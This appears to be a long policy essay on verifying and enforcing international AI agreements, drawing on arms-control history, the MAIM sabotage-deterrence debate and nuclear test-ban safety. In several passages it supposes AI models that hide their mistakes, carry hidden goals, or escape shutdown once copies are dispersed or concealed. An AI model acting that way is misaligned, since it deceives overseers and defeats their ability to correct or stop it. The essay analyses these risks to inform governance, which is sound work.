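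In the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded, after satellites had made missiles easier to count. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to see. In talks that began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. It later asked for access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal no technical details of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than vital secrets. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in 1987.

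The interwar case is the most persuasive, because the same governments in the same years made a deal on the weapons that spies could count but not on the others. General hostility cannot easily explain that difference. However, the evidence as a whole is weaker than the formulas suggest. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, and they judged the temptation to cheat and the danger of exposure from cabinet papers, intelligence reports and memoirs, knowing how each negotiation had ended. Nobody measured *G* or τ. The Soviet record is thin. In the model, both sides know what is at stake, but American officials were largely unaware of what Saddam feared in the Iraq case. The three settings include almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that doesn't show how much of it the tradeoff caused.

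Satellites may not fully explain SALT I either. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched military missiles and civilian space rockets from similar-looking pads. By the early 1970s many of the missiles were in silos, which made them easier to tell apart from the civilian rockets, regardless of photo quality.

### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have developed this point into a wider theory, which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies to AI. The theory describes a technology along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much inspectors need to see. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would learn.

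| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Missiles in silos: satellites can count them | Large warships: spies can watch the shipyards |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel: inspectors must visit, but learn little about other forces | Biotechnology: inspectors must see a lot, and learn too much |

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place both AI and biotechnology in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. This would help a state recognise a rival's weapons, but those weapons could still be unsafe.

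*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the computing behind frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology. A large data centre is easy to find because it needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity and cooling. But the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, spy agencies and the armed forces. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and what they are running. The answers could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and how its best laboratory trains models. They would also help anyone planning to sabotage the site.

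So where a data centre falls depends on what an agreement limits. A limit on the number of chips resembles the naval treaties, because outsiders can see much of what they need to count. A rule about how to train a model is closer to biotechnology, because safe and unsafe training use the same buildings and chips but differ in code and data that developers guard closely.

### How better monitoring can make a deal harder

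In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections offered chances to spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty the two states signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

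Daley expects the same problem to arise in AI agreements and to reinforce itself. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors check it. Better tools for analysing the monitors' data would make it easier to catch a hidden run, but also to infer other information. For example, a series of simple reports on chip use, combined with satellite images and hiring records, might show when a laboratory expects to finish its next model. A state that fears this will provide less data. Its rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home can argue that any remaining doubt is unacceptable. The rival demands more access, which increases the first state's fear.

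Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier. AI adds another difficulty, because a rival can store the data it receives and analyse them later with new models. A state that agrees to share data must therefore guess what future models could learn from them.

The argument for this loop rests on analogy, and no AI agreement has yet tested it. The INF talks are evidence that states can escape the loop. The two sides narrowed the inspections and still reached a deal, because inspectors could use a sensor to answer the one question that mattered and both sides accepted that some violations might go undetected. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which he calls "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be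 able to check what they have collected and kept.

### Monitoring that reveals less

Researchers have begun to design such methods. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres. Devices called network taps record the data passing between servers. A separate, closely guarded set of machines then repeats some of the recorded work to check whether the results match, and only its conclusions leave the building. Neither state has to trust chips that the other has made or modified. The design might later use zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

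In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools will let states and companies prove they follow rules without exposing their secrets. Daley is more cautious. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this does not show how well a whole system would withstand a hostile state.

An independent organisation could in principle solve the problem by inspecting both states and reporting only whether each complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both states trust it to report honestly and to resist spies, and spies penetrated the Iraq inspections. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would do little to keep the United States and China from learning each other's secrets. Its technical body would give both countries everything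 it collected, including inspection results. That would remove the suspicion that the body was hiding something, but each country would have to accept a high level of exposure from the start.

Most of these methods show what computing took place, not whether it was safe. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers. It does not address which work an agreement should allow, or whether the work a developer has declared obeys the rules.

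### What states might leave unchecked

Negotiators have often limited what they could check instead of what they feared most. American and Soviet treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers rather than the nuclear warheads they carried. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), one reason was that it is hard to inspect a warhead without revealing its design. Limiting missiles and bombers worked fairly well, because a warhead is much less of a threat without one to carry it.

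Counting chips can show how fast a rival is able to move, which is what matters most for stability, but it is a poorer measure of safety. A developer can train a model badly with few chips or carefully with many. The count can't show whether the developer has rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes or ignored a test that found signs of misalignment.

There are several reasons to expect negotiators to choose chips anyway. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 possible ways to check limits on AI research, finds that only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, conclude from data on past arms control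 that less intrusive checks are the most feasible for AI. The first working systems may also come from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported chips end up as a test for wider agreements. Governments that begin this way would have experience and equipment for tracking chips, but little of either for judging how developers train models.

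Checks on safety itself are much less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as possible now but reports that the most demanding kind of AI audit, which includes monitoring designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. Testing the products a company sells would not fill the gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that such tests miss models the company uses only internally, including in unsafe research, and do not reveal how it trained a model.

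Some older methods could detect violations that chip counts would miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff would work for many kinds of rule, including rules about development practices. An employee could report, for example, that a company skipped a safety test. But the same employee may know how to build the model, so interviews by a rival's inspectors could expose secrets, the risk that Saddam saw in interviews with his security service. The paper also considers an AI evaluator, trusted by both sides, that could examine a secret model and report only the result. That might one day solve the problem, but the two states would first have to agree that the evaluator had no hidden goals.

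A limit on computing could even discourage safety work. Safety tests run on the same chips as training, so if an agreement capped all the computing a company did, each hour of testing would leave an hour less for training. Negotiators could exempt the tests, but inspectors would then need to tell testing from training, which they couldn't do by counting chips.

Such an agreement might still make AI safer overall, because a slower race leaves more time for testing. But governments might mistake compliance with a chip limit for proof that the models are safe.

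### Whether a shared fear makes imperfect checks enough

Katzke and Futerman think verification can be far from perfect and still be enough when the stakes are highest. They consider artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. They start from the belief, held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. The winner might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army, and a few people who did control it could take over their own country. A rational state would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to race.

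They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. In the text, a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table swaps these last two numbers, apparently by mistake, since holding back would then always be best and trust would not matter.) Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 10*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back if *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11 percent. Even very weak inspections could give a state that much confidence that its rival is holding back.

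The result depends almost entirely on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is *T*, a state should hold back only when *p* is at least 1/(11 − *T*).

| Payoff for racing alone | Confidence in the rival that restraint requires |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| More than 10 | No confidence is enough |

A government that fears superintelligence belongs in the first row. One that expects to control it and dominate the world belongs in the last row, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma and each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Verification can't move a government between rows, because it shows what the rival is doing, not how dangerous the technology is.

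Another example in the same paper shows how demanding the middle ground can be. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would also hold back, a much higher standard than 11 percent.

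Katzke and Futerman also argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish and not yet part of the economy, and therefore among the easiest technologies to control. It would need the very largest data centres, and states could keep their military AI elsewhere. The argument is reasonable for a single giant project, but they acknowledge that it would be weaker if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing. It is also weaker if companies reach superintelligence by steadily improving the models they already sell, since nobody could then separate the dangerous project from ordinary business.

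Imperfect inspections can work even when cheating is tempting, if a state can punish it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. In his main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race, while a country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it isn't discovered in time. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater can then expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it would get by complying. This supports Katzke and Futerman on a less favourable assumption than their own. But at that rate of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

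Inspectors must also discover cheating before the cheater catches up. At the start of Gan's pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with its rival. Both countries keep adding chips, so after two years it would need less than six months. Inspectors then have to monitor more intensively, and after about 19 months the burden of doing so exceeds what either country gains from the deal. Inspectors have even less time when the countries are more alike. If the country behind had as much computing power as its rival, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

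These dates come from assumed values rather than estimates of real countries, and Gan's cost of monitoring includes the resources it uses but not the secrets it exposes. In his example, doubling that cost rules out the pause from the start. Exposure could have the same effect if a government minded it as much as the expense.

Gan finds that a pause lasts longer if both countries also commit to safety research and can verify that the other is doing it. In the example, this extends the pause from about 19 months to more than 25, because the research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive. But the countries would have to inspect each other's safety research, which reveals far more about a developer's models than counting its chips does.

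## The argument for deterrence by threatened sabotage

To agree to slow AI development, rival governments must negotiate terms and, usually, admit inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that could begin without negotiations or inspections. A state would not seek dominance through AI because it would expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

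### How the threat would work

Like Katzke and Futerman's argument, this one starts from the claim that superintelligence would endanger rivals whether or not its builder kept control of it. A state that did control it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might overcome other states' nuclear deterrents. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project early. A promise to use the system peacefully would do little to remove that reason. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that such a promise by the United States would not reassure Russia.

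The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They consider it the most likely route to dominance, because a small lead could quickly become too large for anyone to close. It could also plausibly lead to a loss of control, because people would supervise very little of the work.

Under the proposal, a state that detected a recursion would start with limited, covert interference. It could then move up an "escalation ladder" to open attacks and wider hostilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a detailed critique of the proposal, *Refining MAIM* (2025). The critique does grant that a ladder has the advantage of giving the other side a chance to back down at each step.

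Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, since spies and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. To make this less dangerous, they propose that states tell each other what would provoke an attack, avoid defences that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and gradually add inspections. A government that would never volunteer for inspections might accept them to avoid sabotage. The arrangement would need to last only some years, until states could replace it with one that is easier to verify.

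All of this depends on four premises.

| Premise | Why the authors believe it |
|---|---|
| Rivals can see a dangerous project | It needs huge data centres, and most AI companies guard their information poorly |
| Sabotage works | The hardware is expensive, its supply chains are fragile, and good defences would take a long time to build |
| Rivals understand what would trigger it | States can discuss the limits, and early warnings can make them clearer |
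| Rivals believe the threat | A state whose survival is at stake has a strong reason to act |

### Whether rivals could see a bid coming

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, disputes the first premise. Outsiders can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than competing American models. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to respond, and that at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, often at several sites. Spying that could reveal a rival's progress would also yield secrets worth stealing, so the rival might see it as an attempt to win the race.

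Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for dominance and attack. It might also miss a real bid. When real bids are rare, many alarms can be false even if intelligence is fairly accurate. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a bid, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. About two in three of their alarms would then be false.

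Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that they at least recommend more transparency. MIRI finds this circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give a state the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the state can't tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later, which avoids the circularity only if espionage alone is good enough to show the state when to act.

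Inspections would also show each side where to strike. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states refuse inspections because of this kind of exposure. Under MAIM, the exposure helps restrain states, since each has to leave its own projects vulnerable.

### Whether sabotage would stop it

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly as much as it would if it carried on and was sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

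Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs 5 and success is worth 100. A state that cares only about the average result will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 95 percent chance of stopping the project. If rivals would also punish the attempt itself, imposing a further loss of 45, a 50 percent chance is enough to deter the state.

Strategists call the first approach deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. MIRI doubts that denial alone would be enough, because a developer can restart from an earlier version of its model. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. If sabotage merely delays a project, a state that wants to deter it must threaten punishment, which carries a greater risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that deterrence could not plausibly halt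 progress permanently. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, favours punishment. States would publicly agree that anyone who defects from restraint should lose more than they gained.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and others would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning of its intentions. They also doubt that any state would continue if it faced such a response. But Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state might still believe a threat to damage a few important sites, but it would have less to fear from that threat.

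### Where the line would fall

A recursion may also be a poor threshold for sabotage. MIRI notes that some people expect one to finish before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections leave months to years to respond, and that inspections could support earlier limits if that time proved too short.

MIRI's point about gradual progress is harder to answer. AI systems could take over research one task at a time, without any single step that seems to justify an attack. Setting an earlier limit on what models can do would have other problems. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training.

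Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. The ambiguity is useful in that case, but everyone would recognise a blackout, whereas two governments could look at the same AI company and honestly disagree about whether a recursion had begun. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which the original authors wrote for TIME, sets a higher standard. It says that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation.

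MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily, but drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers have since proposed a treaty to halt dangerous advances.

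### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because a first strike would not have saved the attacker from retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on attacks that work. Because states would have no obvious moment at which to act, he and his RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

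Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two arrangements differ. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had argued that states could not rely on retaliation under MAIM or always identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither, because a state disables a project to remove a danger, not to retaliate. They suggest that American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons are a closer comparison.

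That answers Wildeford and Delaney but supports much of Mazarr's point. MAIM undermines crisis stability because it preserves an incentive to strike first, at least against AI projects. The state under attack would still have its nuclear weapons, which should make an attacker cautious but also makes the threat of sabotage less believable. Iran is also a weak precedent for mutual restraint, because it had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten American nuclear facilities as the United States threatened Iran's.

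Critics also question whether a state that fell behind would be desperate enough to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn those months into an enormous advantage. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that even a large advantage would not overcome a well-prepared nuclear force. A state could never test a disarming attack under real conditions, and its opponent could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help states hide their forces more than it helps others find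 them.

If Fearon is right, a state that loses the race still has its ultimate protection and much less reason to risk war over a data centre. Its leaders might believe otherwise. They might also see a better option than sabotage. Karl Mueller suggests in the same volume that China could let American companies take the lead, steal what they learn and try to put it to better use.

No two states have yet had such an arrangement, so the case for it rests on analogy and on reasoning about incentives. In 2025 MIRI asked why the United States and China were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, beyond restricting exports. In early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that either government thought in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as building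 the best model. This is some evidence against the claim that MAIM will arise by itself, although its supporters can reply that superintelligence has not yet seemed close enough to prompt such threats.

### How the threat could slow a reckless project

If governments believed the threat, it would improve safety mainly by discouraging the most dangerous kind of research. A company that expected sabotage if it handed its research over to AI systems might keep people in charge, which would give them more chances to notice a fault. *Against racing to AGI* adds that mutual deterrence slows both sides, so each can be careful without falling behind.

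The threat of sabotage could also deter a government that would race even if it trusted its rival, which inspections cannot do. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government that values racing alone at 10.5 and mutual restraint at 10 will race however much it trusts its rival. If it sees a 30 percent chance that the rival will disable its project and leave it with 1, the same as if both had raced, the expected value of racing alone falls to about 7.7. The government should then hold back if it is at least 30 percent confident that its rival will do the same.

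When a state is close to building superintelligence, however, the threat of sabotage may encourage haste. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. A laboratory that believed it was a few months from success, and that foreign spies were about to find out, would have a strong reason to skip its remaining safety tests.

### Why it rewards hiding and hardening

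A state that fears sabotage can give up its project or protect it. It might hide its facilities, spread the work over many sites, or make the sites harder to damage or break into. In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. An honest report that a new model had shown dangerous abilities would help safety researchers everywhere, but a rival would also take it as a sign that it was time to attack.

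Hendrycks and Khoja want states to limit their defences for this reason. They warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would lead to panic. RAND's strategists give nearly the opposite advice. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but also to hide, disperse and harden their own in case the promise fails. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also call for a more resilient AI industry, both to deter conflict and to keep American progress going if deterrence fails. They take the survivable nuclear forces of the Cold War as their model.

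Recent policy work tends to favour protecting data centres. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that Congress fix the weaknesses that leave them open to physical attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design that uses existing technology and could protect models from the most capable foreign governments. Neither paper is evidence that MAIM has caused an arms race in defences, because theft and terrorism are reasons enough to protect a data centre.

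Partial protection could be the worst outcome for stability. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone. Governments would then have no milder way to send a warning.

The effect on safety depends on the defence.

| Defence | How it reduces the value of an attack | Effect on outside review and emergency shutdown |
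|---|---|---|
| Strong physical protection | The attacker does less damage | Little, if reviewers can still enter |
| Strict control of access to models | The attacker finds it harder to steal or alter them | Little, if reviewers and safety staff keep their access |
| Dispersed sites and spare copies | No single attack ends the project | Operators may struggle to confirm that every copy has stopped |
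| Concealment | The attacker does not know where to strike | Reviewers may not know that the project exists |

Guards and strict access controls can make AI safer, since they also keep intruders from tampering with a model. Dispersing and hiding AI systems is more worrying. If a developer lost control of a system built to survive a foreign attack, outsiders might be unable to stop it, and even the developer might not find every copy in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, which would at least leave other states able to intervene.

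Covert sabotage might also make faults harder to diagnose. Fearon observes that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy interfered with it or it failed on its own. The same would be true of a model that started to behave strangely. A laboratory under constant attack could mistake misalignment for a rival's sabotage, restore an earlier copy of the model and train the same fault into it again.

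### What stays below the line

Even a perfectly credible threat of sabotage would not prevent most unsafe AI. The threat gives states a reason to stop projects that might upset the balance of power, but a model can be misaligned without being part of such a project. A company could train a model that hides its mistakes and use it to write code for hospitals and power stations, without ever coming close to recursive self-improvement. Rival states would have no reason to intervene, and might not even want the fault corrected.

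The line could also lead developers to take risks just below it. If fully autonomous research would provoke an attack, a company might have one person approve thousands of decisions made by AI systems. A human would technically be involved but provide little real supervision, and a foreign intelligence agency would find it very hard to distinguish this from research that people properly supervise.

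Mazarr thinks most of the danger will come from an accumulation of separate harms, including unintended damage caused by AI systems. Neither country could remedy these harms by attacking the other's data centres. He would rely more on better cybersecurity, disaster preparation, and research on alignment and control. But he would also conceal and disperse AI facilities, which could make it harder for outsiders to tell whether that research was working.

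## What nuclear test bans and nuclear secrecy did to safety

Governments have sought bans on nuclear testing to slow the arms race and keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. But weapon designers used tests to learn whether a warhead might explode in an accident. A ban could therefore ease the rivalry between states while leaving them with more dangerous warheads. The United States has faced this tradeoff twice, during a moratorium from 1958 to 1961 and in the early 1990s.

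### A flaw that came to light after testing stopped

A nuclear warhead contains chemical explosive, which compresses a core of plutonium or uranium to start the nuclear explosion. A fire or a plane crash can set off the chemical explosive. Most early American weapons kept the core and the explosive at least partly separate, so such an accident could not start a chain reaction. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how new designs removed this protection in the mid-1950s. These "boosted" warheads used a little hydrogen gas to get more energy from less material. They were small enough for missiles but left little room to keep the parts separate.

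Designers aimed instead for what they called one-point safety, which means that detonating a warhead's chemical explosive at any one point produces almost no nuclear yield. An accident is likely to set off the explosive at a single point, whereas the warhead works as intended only if the explosive compresses the core evenly from several points at once. In 1968 the US government required that the chance of a yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT from such a detonation be no more than one in a million.

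The computers of the 1950s could not predict how a design would behave, so designers had to test it. Los Alamos held 29 tests of boosted designs between 1955 and 1957, and more than a third of them were safety tests. After President Dwight Eisenhower announced that testing would stop on 31 October 1958, the United States devoted its last series before then almost entirely to one-point safety. Some designs passed and others failed, and nobody yet understood why. The United States went ahead with production of designs that seemed safe.

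The pause gave designers time to study the puzzling results. In June 1959 two of them, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that a warhead's safety seemed to depend heavily on where the detonation began. A design that had passed a test with the detonation starting at one point might therefore fail if it started at another. This cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military halted some production and severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons.

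The moratorium had helped designers find the flaw, but it also kept them from fixing it in the usual way, because a redesigned warhead would need a nuclear test. The alternative was a mechanical device to block a nuclear explosion, which Los Alamos considered very undesirable and, in some important cases, impossible. But Ray Kidder, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, later noted that such devices had worked successfully in American warheads for more than 20 years.

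### Experiments small enough to continue

In August 1959 Los Alamos proposed a third option, which its scientists called "hydronuclear" experiments. They would detonate the chemical explosive around so little plutonium or uranium that no chain reaction could occur. They would repeat the experiment with slightly more material each time until they detected the beginnings of a reaction, then use the results to work out how the complete warhead would behave.

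The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that his staff know that the work was honest and that the president understood it. Eisenhower approved the experiments on condition that none released more energy than a pound of high explosive. His administration decided that they were not nuclear weapon tests, and prepared a public announcement in case it needed one. The first experiment took place underground on 12 January 1960, and by 1 April the scientists had answered the most urgent questions. Los Alamos ran 35 experiments in all. The largest released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, far more than any of the others.

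Los Alamos could fit a safer version of one deployed weapon to the stockpile with confidence because that version had passed a full nuclear test before the moratorium, although Thorn and Westervelt say that this was only by chance. For another weapon, not yet in production, the experiments showed how to make the design safe but not whether it would still work. That weapon had to wait until well after testing resumed in late 1961, and then needed a long series of tests.

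The repair to the first weapon mattered in 1966, when a B-52 bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain. Chemical explosive detonated and scattered plutonium but produced no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the repair. If the repaired bomb only just met the later standard of one in a million, the original's risk would have been more than one in a thousand.

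Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it stops testing. Their laboratory had an interest in that conclusion, since the weapons laboratories argued for years that they could not maintain the arsenal under a ban. The episode supports part of it, because within a year many of the testing staff had moved to other work and the laboratory had to assemble a new team. But the experiments also show that a narrow exception can preserve much of testing's safety benefit if governments agree on what counts as a test.

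That agreement was hard to reach. During talks on a complete ban in the late 1970s, American officials argued at length before deciding that it should permit experiments of up to 100 pounds. In 1991 Kidder thought a limit of about 20 pounds, or perhaps less, would be enough to check one-point safety. In 1995 the US Senate debated whether to fund a new hydronuclear programme, and an amendment in the Congressional Record sought to remove it. President Bill Clinton chose a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He acknowledged in the White House's *Statement by the President on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that monitors could not reliably detect very small tests. Permitted safety experiments would have been hard to tell from cheating, but banning them ruled out the method used to find and fix the faults of 1959.

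### Warheads that were less safe than they could have been

Three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, reviewed the safety of American warheads for the House Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that many warheads lacked protections that engineers had developed in the 1970s.

Only 25 percent of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. An impact at about 100 miles per hour could detonate the conventional kind, while the insensitive kind required at least 1,200. But insensitive explosive contained about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead using it had to be larger and heavier or have a lower yield. Some of the newest warheads also had a fire-resistant pit, a core whose metal shell could contain molten plutonium for several hours in burning aircraft fuel.

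Fifty-two percent of the stockpile had modern electrical protection, made up of two switches called strong links and a part called a weak link. One strong link closed only after receiving a code from an operator, and the other only after sensing the motion of a real flight. Tests indicated that an accident had less than a one in a thousand chance of defeating a given strong link. If the two failed independently, the chance of defeating both was less than one in a million. The weak link was designed to fail in extreme heat before the strong links did, leaving the warhead unable to fire.

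Underground tests of up to 150 kilotons remained legal throughout the 1970s and 1980s, so no ban had prevented these improvements. The armed forces put performance first. In 1983 the government chose conventional rather than insensitive explosive for the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. With insensitive explosive, each missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, lose perhaps 10 percent of its range, or carry somewhat less powerful warheads. Officials considered the safety benefit minor because submarines and their bases were isolated. But the warheads surrounded a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate, and the panel feared that an accident during loading might set off the warheads.

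The panel thought the end of the Cold War allowed a different balance between safety and range. If the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to further cuts, each missile would carry fewer warheads, so a safer Trident could fly farther than the existing one. Easing the rivalry would remove the main reason for accepting the less safe design.

### How many tests the repairs required

The panel did not estimate how many nuclear tests its recommendations would require. The number mattered because supporters of testing were using safety as an argument against a ban. In July 1990 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had written to Senator Edward Kennedy that tests were important for finding and correcting safety weaknesses.

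In *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1991) graded every warhead by its safety features and gave Congress an estimate, which he found depended mostly on how many old weapons the government kept. He revised his figures in December 1991, after President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts that September.

| Plan | Kidder's estimate of nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| Keep to the existing retirement schedule and put insensitive explosive in all remaining warheads | About 80 |
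| Do the same, but retire old weapons faster | About 20 |
| Also replace some warheads with safer existing designs | About 10 |
| After Bush's cuts, upgrade all three remaining missile warheads that lacked insensitive explosive | 11 to 13 |
| Upgrade only the warheads on Minuteman III and Trident II | 6 to 8 |
| Upgrade only the warhead on Minuteman III | 3 to 4 |

The December estimates, in the last three rows, also include fire-resistant pits. Production was also an obstacle. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium cores, had stopped processing plutonium in 1989, and the estimate of 11 to 13 assumed that it would reopen. Kidder called his July figures rough. They were based on the average number of tests for each type of warhead, so a single design that caused unexpected trouble could have added several more tests.

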